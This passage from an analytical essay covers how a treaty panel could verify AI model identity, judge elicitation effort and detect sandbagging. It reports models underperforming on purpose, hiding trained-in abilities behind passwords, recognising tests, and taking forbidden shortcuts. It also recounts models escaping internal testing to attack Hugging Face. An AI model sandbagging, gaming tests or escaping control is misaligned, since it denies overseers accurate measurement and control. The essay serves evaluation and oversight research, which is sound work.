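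Meta caused a similar confusion in April 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The entry reached second place, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* describes it as a conversation-optimised variation, which the public could not get. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's post that put the released version in 32nd place. The entry's full name included the word "Experimental", but LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also tightened its rules.

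*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, counted 43 private variants that Meta tested before the release, including 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Under a treaty limit, a developer with that many versions could submit its weakest, so the panel should choose the version from a complete list.

The dispute over OpenAI's o1 is closer to what a panel would face, because it concerned tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) says that its evaluations covered the "full family of o1 models" and that figures for the product might vary slightly. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi noticed that o1 often scored worse than its preview version, and objected that OpenAI had tested something other than what it released. An OpenAI employee replied on social media that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed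 instructions less well.

OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints in the web version of the card. The dangerous-capability tests and external red teaming used a near-final checkpoint, while most other safety tests used the release version. The complaint was therefore too broad, but it was right about the tests a panel would care about most.

OpenAI argued in its defence that the base model had not changed and that later training had brought only incremental improvements in formatting and following instructions. This argument is fairly convincing for a test of knowledge, since such training is unlikely to teach a model virology, but less so for long tasks that require tools. METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures on such tasks were probably spurious, and some occurred because the model used its tools incorrectly. A model that follows instructions better might avoid many of those failures.

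People sometimes suspect that a model's weights have changed when they haven't. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, many users were sure that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group showed within a day that the weights were the same and that the safeguards were sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A dangerous model may have no product name. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from internal testing. More findings will probably concern unreleased models. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that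 the company has promised this access but has not named a partner or set terms. An outside group could then find a dangerous ability in a checkpoint that OpenAI never sells.

### How to fix a model's identity

A panel can start by asking the developer for a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash on the day of a test without revealing the weights, and anyone who later examines the file can check that it matches. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a computer can hash in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

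If two hashes match, the files are identical, but the match does not show which file a laboratory ran. A mismatch alone does not prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash.

The same weights scored both 60.9% and 55.8% on Terminal-Bench, so the panel also needs a record of the configuration. It should cover the model's standing instructions, the scaffold and tools, the reasoning setting, the computing budget, the safeguards, any fallback model and the version of the test. Laboratories should generate this record automatically and log which model answered each request. Descriptions written from memory are unreliable. Anthropic (2026) had to correct a passage about a grading change in the Mythos 5 system card, because it had not yet made that change when it ran the published tests. A full record allows another laboratory to repeat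 the run, but a dishonest laboratory could still falsify the record.

Sealed storage prevents a developer from substituting a different file once a dispute begins. The developer deposits an encrypted copy of the weights, and the panel checks its hash when it goes in and again when it comes out. The developer's state, the challenger and the panel could each hold part of the key. If opening the file takes all three parts, any one holder can block a retest. If two are enough, the developer's state has to trust the panel not to join the challenger in taking the weights. The deposit proves that the file has not changed in storage, but not that it is the model the developer really uses. It also creates another copy that thieves could steal.

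Attested hardware can show whether a run used a particular weights file. Some processors hash the software they load, and a suitable program can also hash the weights. The chip then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one on deposit. The attestation covers only what runs inside the protected part of the machine, so a router outside it could still send requests to another model. The parties must also trust the manufacturer, which is harder if the company is based in one of the rival states.

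All of these methods need the developer's cooperation. A challenger with access only to the public interface has to work from the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the problem as checking whether a provider's answers come from the model it advertises. The auditor wants few false alarms and few missed substitutions, even if the provider takes countermeasures.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from the interface and another from a trusted copy of the model. Their test compares the average similarity of answers within each set to the average similarity across the two:

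difference = (similarity within set A) + (similarity within set B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B).

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would detect a typical alteration roughly three times in four. Gao and colleagues examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's own weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, so a different pattern does not prove fraud.

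A provider could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that allows for legitimate settings, such as how much randomness the provider adds to the output. These settings make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so, while a substitute model writes individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model at any level of randomness. When competing tests had to allow for the same settings, they had no power to detect a substitute that answered 20 of 200 requests.

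Both methods need a trusted copy of the declared model. A copy is available when the weights are published, as Llama's are, but a challenger would not have one of a rival's secret model, so a laboratory with access to the deposit would have to supply the reference answers. The prompts also matter. Fable 5's safeguards diverted few ordinary sessions but nearly all of Gray Swan's requests, so an audit with everyday questions would have missed most of the switching. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that outside auditors typically cannot control the prompts or see internal logs, and that methods based only on outputs often fail against realistic substitution. A statistical mismatch is best used as grounds for demanding the hash and the logs.

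With this evidence, a panel can state exactly what it judged. In the invented case, it might find that the weights with a given hash, tested without safeguards in the challenger's recorded configuration, averaged 46% over five runs.

### Compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and later checkpoints

If a finding covered only the model with one exact hash, a developer could escape it by changing a single weight. A treaty therefore needs rules for which related models a finding covers. A finding that a model has an ability should cover more related models than a finding that it lacks one, because later training often hides an ability without removing it and can also add new ones.

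| Related model | If the original exceeded the threshold | If the original stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in another file format | Finding applies | Finding applies |
| Compressed copy | Presumed above until a new test shows otherwise | Finding applies |
| Same weights with better tools | Finding applies | New test |
| Fine-tuned copy | Presumed above until a new test shows otherwise | Finding applies only if the training was light and unrelated to the restricted skill |
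| Later checkpoint | Presumed above until a new test shows otherwise | New test, unless the score was far below the limit and the extra training was light |
| Earlier checkpoint | New test | Finding applies, unless the earlier version lacks refusal training |
| Separate model trained on the original's answers | New test | New test |

A hash cannot show that one model descends from another, so developers would have to record the parent checkpoint's hash, the training data and the amount of computing used for each checkpoint. Inspectors with access to the weights of a checkpoint and its parent can check part of this record by comparing them, because light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

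"Light" is the hardest term to define. A limit on the computing used is easy to check, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft already caps further training of existing models this way. But a small amount of training can remove refusals or teach a narrow skill, so the rule should also depend on the training data. If the threshold concerns hacking, a developer that trains the model on hacking tasks should no longer be able to rely on an earlier low score, however little computing the training used.

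For o1, these rules would have required OpenAI either to show that the near-final checkpoint was far below the limit or to test the release version. OpenAI could have started with the tasks that the earlier checkpoint had failed by misreading instructions, which would have taken much less work than repeating everything.

Developers will object that a presumption against every descendant is too harsh, since they may have removed the ability. They can rebut the presumption by proving this, but they should have to show more than that the model refuses, for example by letting testers try to restore the ability through fine-tuning.

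The treaty must also specify whether a finding concerns the model with or without its safeguards. Anthropic judges Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, against its own thresholds, and a panel should also judge the version with fewer safeguards. The developer's staff can run the weights without safeguards, and so could a thief, or anyone at all if the weights are public. Governments have good reason to consider allowing a product if customers can only use it with safeguards, and the panel can help them decide by reporting the product's score next to the score for the weights.

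A product that combines several models needs its own test even if each component stayed below the threshold. One model might be good at finding flaws and another at writing attacks, so together they could do what neither can do alone.

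## How hard must evaluators try to bring out a capability?

Suppose the hashes match in the invented case, so the home laboratory's 31% and the challenger's 46% come from the same weights. Both results can still be correct, because the challenger used a better scaffold and ten times the computing budget. The panel has to decide how much scaffolding and computing the treaty's 40% threshold is meant to allow for.

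The tester's effort can matter more than the choice of model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, but METR had got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model was not in fact dangerous at hacking, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests could not support it.

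### What each kind of effort adds

The easiest improvement is to fix failures that have little to do with ability. A model may put its answer in the wrong format, give up early or waste time on a slow command. A persistent user would reword the prompt or let the model try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of trying again. The researchers let six models submit new answers to the same question without telling them whether earlier answers were right, and counted the best one. Scores rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on five tests.

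However, counting the best answer overstates what a model can do. On HealthBench, a medical test, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't tell the two apart doesn't benefit from the good one. Models also gain more from resubmitting answers when they get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct. Evaluators should give such feedback only if a real attacker would get it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, while a novice in a laboratory may not learn for days that a step went wrong.

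Extra tools help if the model can use them. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. On hacking challenges, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

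The same team tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best. Neither this nor the other extra methods they tried on hacking added more than four points. But their scaffolds were simple, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones that split the work between several agents have done better elsewhere. Spending is also a poor measure of effort. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that minor scaffold choices can multiply the cost of a test tenfold, and that higher spending does not reliably produce better results.

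Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model may process during a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this limit can greatly affect how well models perform at hacking. AISI measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops models before they can finish the long attacks that would matter most to a treaty on hacking.

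In other fields the effect varies. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budgets on five tests above the level that evaluators normally use, and found these average gains:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
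| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two gains of 0.3 points support different conclusions. On HealthBench, the models gained that little with 625 times as many tokens, so more computing doesn't seem to help. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already so generous that the researchers less than doubled it, so the result doesn't show whether a much larger increase would help. Individual models also differed widely from the averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

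Stronger models often gain more from a larger budget. In FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long tasks published by Induction Labs in October 2026, a model gets a budget to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that raising the budget from $10 to $50 lifted Claude Opus 5.5's score from 45.4 to 52.4, and that a $200 budget took it to 58.8. A weaker model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. A laboratory that tested both at $10 would understate Opus's score by at least 13 points and Kimi's by about 4.

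The number of attempts can change a result just as much. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, one laboratory could report 5% by allowing a single attempt, and another could report 92% by allowing 50 and counting any success. A report therefore has to state the number of attempts and the success rate for each task. A model that scores 5% on 100 tasks because it solves only the same five every time will still score 5% after another 49 tries.

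The number of attempts counted per task could decide the invented case, even if the scaffold and budget stayed the same. Suppose the treaty counts a task as solved when any of five runs solves it. A model that averages 31% per run would then score between 31% and 84%, depending on how its successes are spread across the tasks. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the difference is often large. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first published a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then got about 0.72 when it counted several attempts. Anthropic at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that developers can probably raise a 10% success rate easily.

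The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of public software could make that many attempts unobserved. On a live network, hundreds of failed break-ins would probably alert the defenders.

Removing refusals can have the largest effect, because a refused question usually counts as a failure. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions, but it beat the expert baseline after further training that included removing refusals. The original model never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score there. Outside evaluators don't have to find a way around the safeguards if the developer gives them its helpful-only version.

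Fine-tuning a model on the disputed skill takes the most work. OpenAI used its best training methods and assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Training on 264 easier hacking challenges raised the score on professional ones only slightly, within the margin of error. In biology, the model found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than experts did, even after training on data made for that purpose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

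A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that all the leading developers should test versions of their models trained for a specific dangerous task. In 2025, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through.

A laboratory that does nothing badly can still score far below the best possible, because small shortfalls in several of these areas can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that if a tester gets 95% of the possible performance on each of nine aspects of the set-up, and the losses multiply, the model shows only 63% of its ability. At 90% on each aspect, it shows 39%. The losses are not independent, since a larger budget can partly make up for a poor scaffold, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

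### Whose effort should count?

A treaty could base the test on what an ordinary user would get from the model. The home state would favour this standard, because few customers build their own scaffold or pay for ten times the usual computing, so the 31% would probably stand. The standard is reasonable for accidents in everyday use, but it makes little sense for a limit on hacking, which is meant to stop people who will put in more effort than an ordinary user.

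The standard could instead be what a realistic malicious actor could do. This is closer to the actual threat, but evaluators must specify how much money, skill, time and access such an actor has. METR (2025) reviewed the plan for OpenAI's gpt-oss tests and asked the company to spell out such assumptions, which it did. The assumptions excluded some plausible cases, such as attackers building on a version that a biology start-up had heavily retrained for its own work and then released.

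In the invented case, a realistic attacker, such as a criminal group, could probably afford the challenger's budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10, so the challenger's five runs at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. The scaffold is a better ground for objection. If the challenger's specialists spent six months building it and kept it secret, criminals might not be able to match it. The panel could ask for a new run with the challenger's budget and a publicly available scaffold. A score of 44% would mean that the secret scaffold had not been decisive, while at 36% the case would depend on whether a criminal group could build something as good.

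Some governments will worry more about each other than about criminals. If the treaty is meant to stop states from acquiring an automated hacking force, the effort that matters is that of the best-resourced state, which may have the weights, hundreds of specialists and an enormous budget. The challenger's 46% is then only a minimum for what such a state could achieve with the model. No laboratory can reproduce everything that state might do, so a low score would never fully prove that a model is below the threshold.

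The home state's complaint that enough effort makes almost any model look dangerous is also strongest under this standard, and it is partly true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power when it runs to do equally well. But models with more training still score higher at any given computing budget, so effort does not erase the differences between them. The panel can test the complaint by applying the challenger's method to an older model that nobody wants to restrict. If that model also exceeds 40%, the parties chose a limit that is too low for this level of effort, and they should know that before they act on the finding.

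A fixed protocol avoids arguments about hypothetical attackers and is as predictable as any test-based threshold, but it becomes outdated as models improve. AISI found that the leading models' hacking ability appeared to grow about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A protocol written for older models would miss more of the newer models' ability each year.

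The drafters would also have to choose whether to set the budget in tokens or in money. As prices fall, a fixed sum buys more computing, so a capability limit tied to that sum becomes stricter without anyone amending it. A fixed number of tokens keeps results comparable over time but gradually becomes a worse measure of what attackers can afford.

It is probably best to name the actor in the treaty and base the testing protocol on that actor's resources. The parties might agree, for example, that the limit concerns a criminal group with $1 million and six months. A technical body would convert this into tokens, attempts and permitted tools, and update the conversion every year. Fine-tuning would count if such a group could get the weights, which it could if the developer published them or guarded them poorly. Vague wording would revive the dispute, because both laboratories in the invented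 case could claim to have made an "appropriate" effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 12 company frameworks it assessed used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions.

Once the actor is clear, the panel can look for the level of effort at which the model crosses the limit. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so if the budget explains the whole gap between 31% and 46%, each doubling adds about 4.5 points. The model would then reach 40% at about four times the home laboratory's budget. If part of the gain came from the scaffold, the model would need a larger budget than that with the home laboratory's scaffold. The panel can much more easily decide whether a criminal group could afford four times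 the budget than which laboratory tried hard enough.

Governments may also want to know whether the model makes an attack cheaper than hiring people. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon". AI agents currently outperform people on small budgets, while people do better on large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which the two perform equally. A model that matches human hackers only up to $50 worries governments less than one that matches them up to $1 million. The measure stops working if agents become better at every budget.

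### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If the challenger fine-tuned the model, the home state can also object that with enough data the challenger could train almost any model to hack, so the result shows what the challenger built rather than what the developer made. This objection is weaker against better prompts or a larger budget, because these leave the weights unchanged. But a scaffold can still supply expertise if its author writes the plan of attack into the instructions. In OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

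The panel can examine which tasks the model improved on after fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the challenger runs the original weights many times on each task. If the fine-tuned model reliably solves tasks that the original solved occasionally, the training mostly made an existing ability more dependable. If it solves tasks that the original never solved in 50 tries, the training more likely taught it something new. This isn't proof, because a model with a 5% chance of success per try will fail all 50 about 8% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues similarly count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, and they measure reliability separately.

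The training data also helps show whether the model already had an ability. A few hundred examples of how to use a tool or format an answer probably reveal an existing ability, while tens of thousands of worked attacks probably teach a new one. Since even a small set can teach a narrow skill, the panel should also ask who could have written the data. If only experts could have, some of the model's new skill came from them. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

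Giving a weaker base model the same fine-tuning helps show how much of a skill came from the training data and how much from the disputed model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the disputed model from 31% to 60%, and the same training raises an older, weaker model from 12% to 57%. Most of the final skill then came from the training. If the older model reached only 16%, the disputed model contributed something beyond the data. It might have had the skill already, or it might simply learn faster, so the panel should read this result together with the list of unlocked tasks. OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so its comparison underestimates what those rivals could do, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

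Testing a version of the model with only its refusals removed also helps. Any improvement in that version is almost certainly an ability the model already had, because the training taught it to comply without teaching it to hack. Only the further improvement from training on the skill itself is in dispute. OpenAI tested gpt-oss after each kind of training, which makes its results much easier to interpret.

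How much it matters whether a skill was brought out or taught depends on the rule. Under a clause that covers models attackers can "easily" modify, a skill they can teach for $10,000 counts even though it was never in the weights. Victims suffer the same harm either way. But if attackers could teach the same skill to a dozen models that are already public, restricting one more would achieve little. The panel should therefore report what the training cost and how the weaker model did, so that governments can consider both the danger and whether a restriction would reduce it. In the invented case, the challenger changed only the scaffold and the budget, so the objection that the skill was taught would succeed only if the scaffold contained hacking expertise that the model lacked.

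### Setting a protocol and reporting the effort

Agreeing on a protocol before the scored test prevents some of these arguments. Each laboratory should develop its prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, so that it does not tailor them to the 100 scored ones. It should read the logs from practice runs and fix any failures the set-up caused. It should then raise the budget until the score stops improving or the budget reaches what the named actor could afford.

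McFadyen and colleagues have a simple way to check whether a score is still improving. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate, and the researchers call growth below 1 point weak. If the challenger's model scored 46% at the full budget and 41.5% at half, growth would be about 15 points, so 46% would be well below the model's limit. All ten models they examined on hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Evaluators may therefore often have to stop at the actor's budget and report the score as a minimum. Even if the score stops rising, the model may be deliberately underperforming.

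Outside critics should see the plan early enough to improve it. METR made 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss tests, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had dealt with five of the six urgent ones, including a request to show how scores changed with more computing power. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally before testing, but did not disclose them. The review was also limited because METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. In a treaty case, the challenger and the home laboratory should be able to comment on each other's plans.

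Current reporting often leaves out even basic facts. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that evaluated language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they examined, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors. A treaty panel would need the configuration record plus an account of the effort:

| What the report discloses | What the other side can judge from it |
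|---|---|
| The assumed attacker's money, skill, time and access | Whether the test matches the treaty's standard |
| Staff time and expertise spent on prompts and scaffold | Whether such an attacker could do the same |
| Scores at several budgets | Whether the model was still improving |
| Attempts per task and the success rate for each | What the score would be under another counting rule |
| Hints and feedback | Whether the model had help that an attacker would lack |
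| Refusal rates, and which failures were refusals | How much ability the refusals concealed |
| Fine-tuning data and computing, with results for a weaker model | Whether the training revealed the skill or taught it |
| Methods that did not help | Which improvements the laboratory already tried |

Two recent reports show that evaluators can state some of the limits of their tests in a few words. METR (2026) states that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, had access to the model for 10 business days, and did not set out to check compliance with any company threshold, so citing that work as proof that the model was below a limit would be a misuse of it. AISI writes its estimates in a form that a panel could copy. For example, it estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the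 tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite.

Full publication would sometimes be dangerous, because a good scaffold or training set for hacking is useful to hackers. OpenAI described its methods for gpt-oss only in general terms and did not release the modified weights. A laboratory can publish the facts in the table in similarly general terms and give the scaffold, data and logs to the panel in confidence. The developer should not control what the panel may say. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of gpt-oss, and it removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

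Missing details about how hard the testers tried should count more heavily against a low score than against a high one. The panel can check a challenger's score of 46% by reading the logs to see whether the model solved the tasks, and any real successes count however much work went into them. But if the home laboratory reports 31% and does not disclose how hard it tried, the panel cannot tell whether the model was unable to do better or the testers did too little to bring out the capability.

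## Does a low score count if the model may be holding back?

Suppose the challenger in the invented case repeats the test with its better scaffold and larger budget and also gets 31%. Too little effort no longer convincingly explains the low score, but the challenger could still object that the model is sandbagging. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or by its developer. It can arise in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

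### Who or what is holding the score down

A developer can test weakly on purpose, for example by choosing a poor scaffold or stopping early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conflict of interest in which developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. Weak testing doesn't change the model itself, so a competent outside laboratory should get a higher score, and the panel can use that score without proving what the developer intended. The challenger also got 31%, so weak testing by the developer probably doesn't explain the low score here.

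A developer can also train a model to hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this with Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. A model trained in a similar way could get the same low score in every laboratory that ran the standard test, so agreement between the two laboratories would not rule out a hidden ability. Even an honest developer could hide an ability by accident, because a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability can hide it instead (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

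A model may also recognise the test and underperform although nobody trained it to. The developer would then know no more than the panel, so even a sincere denial would carry little weight. According to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sandbag when told to, but had found no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously. That finding is a year old and predates the current models.

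### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers can't easily study hidden abilities in ordinary models because they don't know what is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid known abilities themselves, by training fairly small models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

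Fine-tuning usually worked and needed little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. On one task, explaining errors in code, the models stayed well below their full ability, probably because they could not imitate the demonstrations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance.

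The method is therefore least reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which is a serious problem for a treaty about extreme abilities. If a model can break into systems that defeat the best human hackers, those hackers can't show it how. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if testers can recognise a success, and it often worked in these experiments. But it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds during training.

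### Detecting a model that underperforms

In 2025, AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an exercise that was closer to a panel's task. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test unless a hidden trigger was present. The other three were harmless, although the red team had altered them in ways that might look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which were which. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 in which it could also train the models.

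The percentages show how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
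| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated these figures. Even so, the team did badly. After the first stage, it wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

Yew was a copy of a small, weak model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and suspected it was holding back when it performed no better than the small one. A government could easily make the same mistake about a rival's expensive model that is simply bad at hacking.

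Training on one correct demonstration revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking, but a later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points. Sandbagging had lowered that score by only 13 points. The check would have detected the sandbagging but greatly overstated it, because the training would also have improved the model.

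Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect record, because their opponent always played the same moves, so they could repeat the winning game.

A panel that suspects hidden hacking skill needs to train the model on hacking, because two other results show that easier checks can miss it. Training Oak on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one kind of problem often recovered hidden performance on others. Training the models to stop refusing also recovered none of the hidden performance, so a low score from a helpful-only version doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

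Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, including those from an easier trial round, and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. It may also be easier to get full performance from models trained to underperform habitually than from models that reason about when to underperform. But a model that has to reason about it may leave traces in its written reasoning, which the tested models did not.

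They recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging instead of relying on detection. This suits a panel, which has to establish what a model can do but doesn't always need to know why it scored low. If the treaty's named attacker could do the same fine-tuning, the higher score after fine-tuning counts whether or not the model was holding back. The panel would need proof of concealment only if someone accused the developer of cheating, which is a separate and much more serious charge.

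### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

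This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about whether they are being tested unasked or change their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak link between internal signs that a model recognises a test and what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures, including how well a model detects tests and how much its behaviour shifts, across 37 open-weight models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

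AISI's newest evidence comes from its tests of leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). That test was an alignment evaluation, not a capability test. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it deceives people.

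A panel can infer that a model like Mythos 5.2 could probably recognise a capability test as well, but not that 96% of the model's capability results are unreliable or that any of its scores was too low. A model that recognises a test can respond in different ways. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes underperforming on capability tests from appearing safer and more cooperative than usual, and evidence that a model does the second is not evidence that it does the first.

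Recognizing a test might even raise a model's capability score. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the written reasoning of one open model, Qwen3-32B. When the model treated a request as a test of its ability, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

There is also some evidence that awareness of being tested changes how current models behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, on the effect of telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark. When told this, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If a badly built test counted such shortcuts as successes, Fable 5.2's score would drop even though its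 ability had not changed.

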